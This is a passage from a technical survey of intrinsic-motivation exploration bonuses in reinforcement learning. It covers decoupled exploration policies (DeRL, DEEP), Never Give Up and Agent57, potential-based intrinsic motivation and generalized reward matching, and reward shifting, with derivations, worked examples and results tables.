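With two policies, the bonus does not have to be faded out. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train an exploration policy on the task reward plus the bonus and use it to collect all the data. They train a task policy on the same transitions using only the task reward, and call this design Decoupled RL (DeRL).

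The task policy has to learn off-policy, meaning from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this because it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over a′

whatever the exploration policy did next. The bonus does not appear in this formula, so the task policy's objective is free of it from the first update, whereas with a fading bonus weight this is true only at the end.

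Training a separate task policy removes the bonus from that policy's objective, but the bonus still determines what the policy can learn, because it drives the exploration policy that collects the data. Suppose the exploration policy has settled on watching the TV and never enters the goal. Every reward in the data is then zero, so the task policy cannot learn to prefer the goal. If the data include some entries into the goal, Q-learning can identify the action that led there, even if the exploration policy seldom takes it.

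Schäfer and colleagues tested DeRL on two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a square grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step. It gets a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. On a grid with 30 rows, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a billion episodes. In Hallway, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and another 1 whenever it has stayed there for ten steps, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step it moves right or stays in place. Some versions have empty cells beyond the goal, which attract an agent that seeks novelty.

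The exploration policy in DeRL always used A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The task policy used A2C, PPO or DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). The table gives task returns averaged over all of training, so a higher figure can mean faster learning, a better final policy or both. All rows except the first use a count bonus. The numbers after "Hallway" are the distance to the goal and the number of cells beyond it.

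| Method | DeepSea 14 | DeepSea 20 | DeepSea 24 | Hallway 10–10 | Hallway 20–20 | Hallway 30–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, no bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| A2C, one policy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| DeRL, task policy A2C | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| DeRL, task policy PPO | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| DeRL, task policy DQN | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

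Training separate policies did not consistently give better results. In the longest Hallway, the count bonus turned A2C's positive return negative, and a separate A2C task policy recovered only about half of the loss. DQN did well in DeepSea but failed in every Hallway. Schäfer and colleagues report that in some tasks DeRL reached high returns in up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best single-policy method.

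Most of the single-policy agents, and some DeRL runs, learned to reach the goal in Hallway and then moved back and forth between it and the cell on its left. In Hallway 10–10 this behaviour earns 0.85, while staying at the goal would earn about 1.8. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that agents rarely discover the reward for staying because each step of staying is penalised. An agent choosing at random among the three actions would stay ten times in a row about once in 59,000 attempts. If the exploration policy almost never stays that long, the task policy has hardly any examples to learn from.

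DeRL also did not remove the need to choose a bonus weight. Schäfer and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100. In a ten-row DeepSea, DeRL with A2C or DQN came close to the best return at almost every weight. But in Hallway 10–10, no method learned much when the weight was very low or very high.

### When the two policies drift apart

When the task policy uses A2C or PPO, DeRL corrects for the other policy's choices by multiplying each update by

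ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

If the task policy would take an action 90 per cent of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1 per cent of the time, then ρ is 90, and a single example can change the task policy greatly. If the probabilities are reversed, ρ is about 0.01 and the example has almost no effect. In DeepSea 14, Schäfer and colleagues found that swings in these weights coincided with some of the sudden drops in the task policy's return. Clipping the weights gave similar results.

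DQN needs no such weights, but it still has to estimate the value of actions that rarely appear in the data. The maximum in its update favours estimates that happen to be too high. An agent that acts on its own estimates eventually tries the overrated action and learns that its estimate was too high. A task policy that never collects data can't correct its estimates this way, which may be part of why DQN failed in Hallway.

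As a remedy, Schäfer and colleagues penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which made returns less variable. The penalty can apply to either policy, and the choice matters for policy invariance. Applying it to the exploration policy keeps the task policy's objective free of the bonus, whereas applying it to the task policy lets the bonus influence that policy again by pulling it towards the exploration policy's behaviour.

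Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, keep the data relevant by letting both policies choose the actions. In their method, DEEP, the exploration policy maximises the bonus alone and the task policy learns from task reward. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to

π_task(a | s) × π_explore(a | s)

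Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the exploration policy gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The agent then takes them with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. It explores more than it would under the task policy alone, but rarely takes an action to which the task policy gives a very low probability. This limits the gap between the policies, but if that low probability is a mistake, the agent will seldom collect the data that would correct it.

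DEEP also recalculates each bonus when the exploration policy trains on a stored transition, because a bonus saved with the transition may reward a state that is no longer novel.

Whitney and colleagues tested the bias on a 40-by-40 grid, giving every agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy so that none had to find the goal unaided. Q-learning without a bonus quickly reached the optimal policy, but an agent trained on task reward plus bonus kept exploring instead. DEEP's task policy learned as quickly as plain Q-learning, and DEEP visited far more of the grid during training than either of the other agents.

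They then used four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a harder version with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. The underlying algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC). Over eight runs each, adding the bonus to the reward hurt SAC on two of the original tasks and made no difference on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two. DEEP did about as well as SAC or slightly better on the original tasks, and did best on the harder versions.

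Whitney and colleagues also tried learning separate Q-functions for the task reward and the bonus but training a single policy on their sum. This never beat adding the bonus to the reward, so the gain came from having separate policies. The task policy's objective excludes the exploration bonus but still includes SAC's reward for acting randomly, so their claim that this policy is unbiased needs qualification.

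DEEP can also explore too widely. When Whitney and colleagues placed a very small goal near the start of a long corridor, SAC's random movements found it sooner than DEEP did. But when they placed a poor goal near the start and a better one at the far end, SAC settled on the poor one, while DEEP went on to find the better one.

### Never Give Up

A bonus that resets each episode never fades on its own, and with a separate task policy it doesn't have to. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, wanted the agent to keep returning to familiar places, since these may lead to others it has not explored. Their bonus is

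b = b_episode × min( max(α, 1), 5 )

where b_episode is close to 1/√n, and n counts similar observations earlier in the episode. The factor α comes from RND and is higher for observations that are unusual over the whole of training. As it cannot reduce the multiplier below 1, the episodic part of the bonus remains.

The agent, NGU, trains 32 policies in one neural network. Each policy maximises the task reward plus b times its own bonus weight, and the weights range from 0 to 0.3. The discount factor is 0.997 for the policy with weight zero and 0.99 for the policy with weight 0.3. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the scores of the weight-zero policy.

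Unlike DeRL's task policy, this policy collects its own data. By default, each policy learns only from games played with its own weight. When half of the training data came from the other policies instead, scores fell slightly in hard-to-explore games. The weight-zero policy therefore seems to benefit from exploration mainly through the shared network, which learns useful features and skills even before the agent finds any task reward.

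The table compares three agents, with each agent's results averaged over three runs of 35 billion frames. The agent without a bonus is R2D2, a Q-learning agent with memory, trained here with NGU's loss. NGU builds on R2D2.

| Game | No bonus | One policy, with bonus | 32 policies, score at weight zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
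| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 876 | 1,700 |
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

In Pong the single policy with a bonus loses badly, and the weight-zero policy recovers nearly all the loss. But in Breakout and Beam Rider the weight-zero policy scores well below both other agents. Its objective contains no bonus, so a change in the optimal policy cannot explain this. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that features learned for the bonus interfere with the task in the shared network. Another possible cause is that NGU picks one of the 32 policies at random for each game, so the weight-zero policy plays only about one game in 32.

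In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with the highest bonus weight scored more task points than the policy with zero bonus weight. Scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which takes many steps that bring no immediate reward and some that the agent cannot undo. The high-bonus policy took those steps for the bonus, while the zero-bonus policy did not learn their value from task reward alone.

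### Agent57 and the choice of the final policy

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made two main changes to NGU. One was to give the task reward and the bonus separate value networks, much like RND's two critics. This leaves each policy's objective the same but makes training more stable when the two rewards differ greatly in size or noisiness.

The other change replaces NGU's random choice among the 32 policies with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. Before each game, it picks a policy, which sets the bonus weight and discount factor. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it favours policies with high task scores over the last 160 games, with some allowance for those it has rarely tried. A policy that helps early in training can therefore be chosen less often later, without a schedule fixed in advance.

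Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games of the usual test set. NGU had done so in 51. Agent57 needed a lot of data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 2,800 in Asterix after 1 billion frames and 763,000 after 90 billion. MEME, a later agent, scored 862,000 after 200 million frames.

Agent57's bandit also picks the policy for the final evaluation, based on task score, so that policy may have a bonus weight above zero. This compares the candidates directly on performance, but does not guarantee that the final policy's objective is free of the bonus. In a case like NGU's in Montezuma's Revenge, the rule would favour the exploring policy.

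## Subtracting the bonus again within the episode

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), which makes the bonus add up to zero in every episode. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when their total is subtracted. PBIM trains a single policy and never ends the bonus, whereas fading methods end it at some point in training and two-policy methods keep it out of one policy's objective.

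### Every bonus is almost potential-based already

Take an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, and let bₜ be the weighted bonus at step t. Write Uₜ for the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode:

Uₜ = bₜ + γbₜ₊₁ + γ²bₜ₊₂ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the total from the next step, so

bₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

If we define the potential at step t as Φₜ = −Uₜ, then bₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, which is the potential-based form. The designer doesn't need to know Uₜ in advance, because the formula gives the same bonus that the agent already receives.

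Some bonuses can still change the optimal policy, because these potentials depend on what the agent will do later. As in the earlier derivation for episodes that end, the added reward totals γ^N Φ_end − Φ₀, where Φ_end is the potential after the last step. No bonuses remain after that step, so Φ_end is zero and the total is −Φ₀ = U₀. This is the discounted total of all the bonuses, which differs from path to path, whereas in ordinary shaping −Φ₀ is a fixed number for the starting state.

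Grześ's remedy of a zero final potential therefore does not help. PBIM instead sets Φ_end to −U₀/γ^N, so that the two terms of the total cancel. Only the reward on the last step has to change. In place of its ordinary bonus, the agent receives

−( b₀/γ^(N−1) + b₁/γ^(N−2) + … + b_(N−2)/γ )

The last step's bonus cancels out, since it would be added and subtracted at the same step. The formula divides each earlier bonus by γ once for every step since the agent received it, to offset the discounting of the later subtraction.

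For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the agent receive bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 before a fourth and last step. The final charge is

1/0.729 + 0.5/0.81 + 0.25/0.9 ≈ 2.267

Discounted to the start of the episode, the penalty three steps later is 0.729 times its size, or 1.6525. This equals the sum of the discounted bonuses, 1 + 0.45 + 0.2025.

A program can do this by storing one extra number, the agent's current debt. After each step it adds the new bonus to the debt and divides the result by γ. In the example, the debt is 1.11 after the first step, 1.79 after the second and 2.27 after the third. In long episodes, the repeated division makes the amount subtracted for early bonuses much larger than the bonuses themselves, which is a serious problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

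### Why the ranking of actions survives

A total of zero over the whole episode is not quite enough for policy invariance, because the agent also makes choices partway through, when it has already received some bonuses and still has to repay them. At step t, the discounted total of the bonuses and charges still to come is

−( b₀/γ^t + b₁/γ^(t−1) + … + bₜ₋₁/γ )

From step t onward, the bonuses and the final subtraction together contribute minus the bonus total still to be subtracted at step t, which includes only bonuses from before that step. Any later bonus increases both the agent's return and the final subtraction by the same discounted amount, so the two cancel.

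In the example, the agent owes 1.79 after two steps. If it collects the 0.25 and then ends the episode, the remaining payments are worth 0.25 − 0.9 × 2.267 = −1.79. If it takes a step that earns no bonus instead, the debt grows to 1.99 and is worth 0.9 × 1.99 = 1.79 when the agent repays it one step later. Whatever the agent does next, the added reward still to come is worth −1.79. Writing h for the history of the episode so far, we get

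Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − debt(h)

The debt doesn't depend on the next action, so PBIM, like ordinary shaping, is policy-invariant in the strict sense.

Forbes and colleagues derive this from a more general result. A potential may depend on anything, including the whole of training, as long as the expected value of γ^(N−t) Φ_end − Φₜ does not depend on the action at step t. The original theorem satisfies this condition, and so does Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko's 2012 extension to potentials that change over time. In PBIM, both terms depend on the agent's action, but subtracting them cancels the dependence.

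### Bonuses that depend on later actions

The proof assumes that the bonus for a step does not depend on the agent's later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition because they depend only on what the agent has already done.

Suppose instead that the bonus for the first step is 1 if the agent goes left on the second step and 0 if it goes right. A program could compute this bonus after the episode, before training the agent on the data. The bonus still cancels over the whole episode, but the return from the second step onward includes only the subtraction. With γ = 0.9, going left lowers that return by 1.11, while going right leaves it unchanged. The agent will therefore go right even if going left would add 1 more to the task return.

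Forbes and colleagues name empowerment, the bonus for states in which the agent's actions have a large influence, as the main exception to their assumption because, they say, it values states partly by future actions. This is true of only some versions. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) defines empowerment, much as in the alarm example, as a maximum over every way the agent could choose its next K actions, so a state's value does not depend on what the agent goes on to do there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats exact empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the policy. PBIM's proof therefore covers exact empowerment in a fixed environment, but not versions that measure the influence of the actions the agent's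 own policy would choose, because changing how the agent acts later then changes the bonus for an earlier state.

### Removing the average

Exploration bonuses are usually positive, so under PBIM the agent gets a positive reward on every step except the last, when it gets a large negative one. Until it learns how the final penalty relates to the earlier bonuses, it may undervalue the places it reaches late in the episode, which are often the ones that matter in an exploration task.

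Subtracting the bonus at the end of an episode can make the goal look bad to the agent. Suppose γ is 0.995 and the agent collects a bonus of 0.01 on each of 99 steps, then enters a goal worth 1 on the hundredth. The final subtraction is about 1.29, so the step into the goal brings a net reward of −0.29. The accumulated bonus would have been subtracted wherever the episode ended, but an inexperienced agent has no way of knowing that.

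To fix this, Forbes and colleagues subtract a running average of past bonuses from each new bonus, then subtract the adjusted bonuses at the end of the episode. With an average of 0.5, the bonuses in the first example become 0.5, 0 and −0.25, and the amount subtracted at the end falls from 2.27 to 0.41. This normalized version is PBIM applied to a different bonus, so the same proof covers it.

They state that the expected reward on the last step is then zero. This holds if bonuses have the same average at every stage of an episode. But episodic count bonuses tend to be higher near the start, and the formula for the final subtraction gives early bonuses the most weight, so on average something is still subtracted on the last step.

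### Repaying sooner

In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues let the agent repay at any time and call the result generalized reward matching (GRM). A matching function m(t, i) sets the share of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The reward at step t is then

bₜ − Σ m(t, i) · bᵢ/γ^(t−i), summed over i from 0 to t

The matching function must meet two conditions. The shares of each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, so that the total subtracted equals the bonus. And m(t, i) must be zero when t is earlier than i, so that no part of a bonus is subtracted before the agent receives it.

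In their experiments the agent repays each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 it returns every bonus immediately, which amounts to having no bonus. If D is at least N − 1, all repayments fall on the last step, which is PBIM. With D = 1 the reward on most steps is

bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ

In the example, the agent then receives 1, −0.61, −0.31 and −0.28, and the discounted total is again zero. This is potential-based shaping with the latest bonus, divided by γ, as the potential. The agent gains by moving to a more novel place and loses by moving back to a familiar one. NovelD uses nearly the same difference but clips the losses to zero.

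Forbes and colleagues claim that GRM and potential-based shaping describe exactly the same set of rewards. They correctly prove that every GRM reward is potential-based, if any kind of potential is allowed. Their proof that every potential-based reward is also a GRM reward divides by 1 − m(t, t) at every step. On the last step, m(t, t) has to be 1 because there is no later step in which to subtract the bonus, so the proof divides by zero there.

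A one-step episode gives a counterexample to the claim. If the starting potential is 2 and the final potential is 0, ordinary shaping gives a reward of −2. GRM can only give 0, since it must subtract any bonus in the same step. In general, a GRM reward totals zero over the episode, whereas shaping with a zero final potential totals −Φ(s₀). This difference doesn't affect the best policy because it depends only on the starting state. Any potential-based reward that totals zero on every path and does not depend on later actions is a GRM reward, because applying PBIM to it leaves it unchanged. The claim therefore holds up to a term that depends only on the starting state.

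### Exploration that depends on the critic's mistakes

Like ordinary shaping, PBIM and GRM steer exploration only as long as the agent's critic predicts the later repayments badly.

Suppose the agent has no earlier bonuses left to subtract and takes an action that earns a bonus of 1, with γ = 0.9. The amount left to subtract is now 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A critic that predicts returns correctly lowers its estimate of the return from the next step by that amount, which discounts to 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 at the time of the action. This cancels the bonus, so the bonus does not lead PPO to favour the action. If the critic has not learned to predict the subtraction, nothing cancels the bonus, and PPO makes the action more likely.

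Forbes and colleagues subtract the bonuses at the end of the episode to make it hard for the agent to discover that they are worthless in the long run. They borrow the term "reward horizon" from a 2004 thesis by Adam Laud for the delay between an action and the returns that depend on it. Designers usually add rewards to shorten this delay, but PBIM lengthens it for the bonuses.

When a Q-learning agent updates its estimates one step at a time as it plays, the first subtraction at the end of an episode changes only the estimate for the last state and action. On a later visit, that estimate changes the one before it, and so on backwards. If the agent repeats the same 100-step route, the subtraction takes about 100 episodes to affect the estimate for the first step. With D = 10, the effect has to move back only ten steps.

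Until the critic has learned to predict the subtractions, the agent can have the same incentives to stall or wander as with a plain bonus. Once it has learned, the bonus no longer guides exploration, and the agent goes back to exploring by chance, even if it hasn't yet found any task reward. The theorem doesn't rule out either outcome, since it concerns only which policies are optimal.

PIES has a similar trade-off, but it lets the designer decide when the advice stops influencing the agent. With PBIM and GRM, the influence ends when the critic has learned enough, which the designer can control only roughly, through the delay D. A short delay may end exploration too soon, and a long one may leave the agent pursuing bonuses until training stops.

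### DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in an 8-by-8 version of DoorKey, using the episodic count bonus α/n. The agent sees at most a 7-by-7 area in front of it, so they used PPO with an LSTM, a network with memory. They ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel, for 10 million steps in total. They compared eight reward schemes: no bonus, the plain bonus, and normalized and unnormalized versions of PBIM, GRM with D = 10, and GRM with D = 1.

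The smallest of the three bonus weights is 0.005, which is easy to misread as 0.05 in the longer paper's table. The original PBIM paper clearly gives 0.005, as does *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024). The student abstract's table misprints the largest weight as 0.25, but its figure captions give 0.025.

The table below shows the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Fewer is better, since the task is to reach the goal as fast as possible. The last column shows how long training took to converge at the highest weight. Forbes and colleagues count a run as converged if the agent reached the goal before the 640-step limit in all of its last 1,000 records.

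| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Million steps to converge, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | not converged | not converged | – |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| PBIM, not normalized | 37.1 | not converged | not converged | – |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.19 |
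| GRM, D = 10, not normalized | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.67 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalized | 36.2 | not converged | 35.7 | 5.86 |

The runs that did not converge averaged about 635 steps per episode, so the agents hardly ever reached the goal. At γ = 0.995 the agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but with the plain bonus it ended up taking about 25 steps more than necessary. This fits the stalling inequality, under which waiting beside the goal earns more return than entering it at both settings.

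GRM with D = 10 kept the benefit of the bonus and removed nearly all of the delay, with or without normalization. Normalized PBIM converged almost as quickly but still took 51.2 steps at the highest weight, about 13 more than GRM with D = 10. The shortest route is optimal under PBIM, so the agent had not learned an optimal policy after 10 million steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that subtracting the bonus late can mislead the agent too strongly. If so, the agent was still taking extra steps for bonuses that would later be subtracted.

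Without normalization, PBIM failed at both higher weights, as one would expect if the final charge made the goal look bad.

At the lowest weight, which is too low to make waiting beside the goal worthwhile, all eight agents learned the task and ended within two steps of one another. The plain bonus converged after 1.46 million steps, ahead of normalized PBIM at 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues think the PBIM agent learned to ignore the bonus before it had solved the task. PBIM was still faster than no bonus, which took 2.95 million steps. GRM with D = 10 and no normalization was faster than the plain bonus, at 1.01 million, but normalized GRM with D = 1 converged later than the agent without a bonus.

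These times can mislead because Forbes and colleagues measure the time until the average episode length first falls below the run's own final average, so an agent that ends with a shorter route has a stricter target. They point out that this makes normalized GRM with D = 10 look slow at the lowest weight, although it learned to reach the goal consistently before the plain-bonus agent did.

The results for D = 1 without normalization are hard to interpret. That agent failed at a weight of 0.02 and had the shortest episodes of all at 0.025. Forbes and colleagues argue that when successive bonuses are about equal to some amount b, the net reward is

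b − b/γ = −b(1 − γ)/γ

The agent therefore receives a small penalty for staying in novel areas, and they expect the penalty to do more harm when γ is high. But by this formula the penalty per step falls from b/99 at γ = 0.99 to b/199 at γ = 0.995. They attribute the success at 0.025 to the stronger bonus.

Chance is another possible explanation. The 16 parallel copies appear to have supplied data for a single agent per scheme and setting. If so, the paper's significance tests compare the episodes of one trained agent with those of another, and do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The large gap between the plain bonus and GRM with D = 10 appears at both higher weights, so it is more convincing than differences that appear only once.

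### Walking along a cliff

A second experiment tested whether the methods stop an unhelpful bonus from doing harm. In cliff walking, the agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. The squares between them are a cliff. Falling off gives −100, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. The episode ends when the agent falls off, reaches the goal or has taken 50 steps. The best route runs along the edge of the cliff, takes 13 moves and earns 88 in total.

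Forbes and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents for 5,000 episodes, with ten runs per scheme. The bonus was RND, with a weight of 1,000 and a learning rate so low that the bonus would not fade. The task is easy enough that Q-learning without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. Agents with normalized PBIM or GRM learned at a similar rate. Agents with plain RND took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and those with unnormalized PBIM or unnormalized GRM with D = 10 fell in between.

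Forbes and colleagues then tested the trained agents without random actions. Only three schemes led to the 13-move route in every run: no bonus, normalized GRM with D = 1, and unnormalized GRM with D = 1. For normalized PBIM and normalized GRM with D = 10, taking the most common action in each square gave the best route, but some agents took longer. Agents trained with unnormalized GRM and D = 10 were noticeably slower.

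D = 1 probably did best because the table of values has only one estimate for each square and action, and doesn't record how much bonus remains to be subtracted. Suppose a PBIM agent next to the goal makes a detour that earns bonuses totalling 10 and returns to the same square. The detour increases the final subtraction by at least 10, but the table's single estimate for entering the goal from that square averages over visits with small and large subtractions. Ignoring discounting and move penalties, Q-learning values the detour at 10 plus that same estimate, which is more than the value of entering the goal directly. The proof of invariance compares actions given the same history, which the table doesn't record.

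The problem hardly arises when D = 1. RND's bonus depends on the square the agent enters and barely changed during training, so the agent's current square determines how much will be subtracted next. The table therefore contains all the information the agent needs, and the reward is close to ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. When D is larger, an agent with memory, like the one in DoorKey, can in principle keep track of the bonuses still to be subtracted, but it has to learn to do so.

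In the original PBIM paper, Forbes and colleagues had run the same test but reduced the rate of random actions more slowly, over 4,000 episodes. Agents with plain RND or unnormalized PBIM never learned to reach the goal, while agents with normalized PBIM earned as much as those with no bonus. The harm from RND therefore varied a good deal with the set-up, but normalized PBIM limited it in both tests.

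Both papers also use a cliff 50 squares long, where random moves are unlikely to reach the goal and a bonus should help. In the first, no agent learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes, and the RND agents never got past the 42nd column. The PBIM agents did earn significantly more than those without a bonus. In the second, Forbes and colleagues found that all eight schemes led to nearly the best route and Q-learning without a bonus was among the most successful. These results are therefore weak evidence that PBIM helps an agent find a distant reward.

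## Potentials over what the agent has learned

PBIM and GRM cancel every bonus by the end of the episode, even though the agent's discoveries may still be useful in the next one. A potential can instead depend on everything the agent has observed since training began, without resetting between episodes. The simplest case is a potential that stays fixed throughout training, because it has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

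### Starting values in place of rewards

Wiewiora's proof compares two Q-learning agents that keep their values in tables and have the same experiences. The first starts with some table Q and receives potential-based shaping. The second receives only the task reward, but its table starts Φ(s) higher in every state s. At each step, Q-learning corrects one entry by a fixed fraction of an error. For the first agent the error is

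r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and for the second it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two errors are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and can come out of the maximum. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the second stays Φ(s) higher throughout training. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values, such as ε-greedy, gives both agents the same action probabilities.

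If the potential is 1 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the added reward is 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 on every step, so subtracting 0.01 from each reward has the same effect as starting all Q-values 1 higher. If the task gives a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, no true Q-value exceeds 1, so the higher starting values are optimistic. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unrewarded try of an action lowers its value from 1 to 0.999. Untried actions still have a value of 1, so a greedy agent chooses them next. An agent receives an exploration bonus, by contrast, only after it has tried the action.

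As the agent learns the true values, the optimism disappears and the optimal policy is unchanged. But the starting values can greatly affect how long this takes. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when the Q-values start too low. In deterministic environments, an optimistic start keeps this time polynomial.

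Even a perfect potential can fail if the initial Q-values are wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used each state's true optimal value as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 soon learned the task, but those that started at 1 or −1 did not learn it within 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the first group in effect started at the true values and the others started 1 too high or too low. An agent that starts too high has to try every action, possibly several times, while one that starts too low tends to repeat whatever it tried first, because even a poor action looks better than an untried one.

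### When episodes can end early

A constant of −0.01 per step matches a potential of 1 only if the episode never ends. Over N steps it adds up to

−0.01 × (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)) = −(1 − γ^N)

which is −0.01 for one step and −0.63 for a hundred, so the agent can reduce its loss by ending the episode sooner. Suppose a goal worth 1 is K steps away, and one step away is a pit that ends the episode with no task reward. Falling into the pit is worth −0.01. Walking to the goal is worth γ^(K−1) − (1 − γ^K), which for K = 100 is −0.26. The agent does better to jump into the pit whenever the goal is more than 70 steps away.

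*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same problem in rewards learned from human preferences, where the data may not determine a constant. Under Grześ's rule that the final potential must be zero, the last step must carry a penalty of 1 instead of 0.01, and every path then totals −1. Müller and Kudenko warn that such a large penalty on the last step can make an inexperienced agent avoid all endings, and that an equally large bonus can make it seek any ending.

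### Reward shifting

In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) shifted rewards by a constant to make agents with neural networks explore. They argue that a negative constant makes a Q-network optimistic, as it does a Q-table. This requires what they call a mild assumption, that the network's estimates for rarely visited situations stay near their starting values even though training on one situation also changes the estimates for others.

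Their analysis also explains why adding RND to Q-learning can reduce exploration. In their version, the bonus lies between 0 and 1 and starts near 1 everywhere. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 corresponds to a potential of −100, so the agent in effect starts with Q-values that are 100 too low. Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive. The agent then received a larger penalty in familiar situations than in new ones.

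They tested this with DQN on MountainCar and four MiniGrid mazes, with ten runs each. Plain RND always did worse than DQN without a bonus. DQN with a shift of −0.5 did better than DQN alone, and RND with a shift of −1.5 did better than RND with −1.0. In a wider test of shifts from −0.05 to −10, values between −1 and −2.5 worked well, while very large ones slowed learning. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −10 corresponds to starting values of 1,000, and the agent must unlearn most of that before a goal reward of 1 can affect its behavior.

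Sun and colleagues say the shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko point out that this claim omits the condition on final states. The error could not show up in the five tasks, because their episodes end early only when the agent reaches the goal, so a penalty per step favours the same behaviour as the task. The shift also doesn't make RND policy-invariant, because it corrects only the pessimistic start.

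### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential cannot record what the agent has discovered. Devlin and Kudenko's extension of 2012 allows the potential to change with time t:

F = γΦ(s′, t+1) − Φ(s, t)

The terms still cancel in pairs as long as the number added when the agent enters a state is the same number subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a state's potential is 2 when the agent arrives, and a network update then raises it to 5. The next reward must still subtract 2. If the program recalculates the potential and subtracts 5, the extra 3 never cancels.

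Policy invariance still holds in a task that never ends, but Müller and Kudenko note that no choice of starting Q-values can reproduce how the agent learns when the potential changes. For example, suppose two actions lead from state s to the same next state. The agent tries the first action while both states have potential 0, so the added reward is 0. It tries the second after the potential of the next state has risen to 1, while that of s is still 0, so the added reward is γ. The second action then looks better for a while. Adding a potential to the starting Q-values would have raised the values of both actions equally.

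The agent's own value estimates can supply a changing potential. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, use a slowly updated copy of the agent's Q-network, trained to give extra weight to rare successes. They claim policy invariance only while each version of the potential is held fixed, which does not establish that an agent trained across many versions converges to an optimal policy. Such a potential also gives the agent little guidance toward its first reward, because the value estimates are nearly the same everywhere before any success. SLOPE also uses demonstrations of the task.

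### The history as part of the state

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) bases the potential on the agent's whole history. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which each state consists of the ordinary state s and the history h of everything the agent has observed so far. A BAMDP policy chooses an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best policy for a given probability distribution over environments is the Bayes-optimal agent that Kolter and Ng compared their own agent with.

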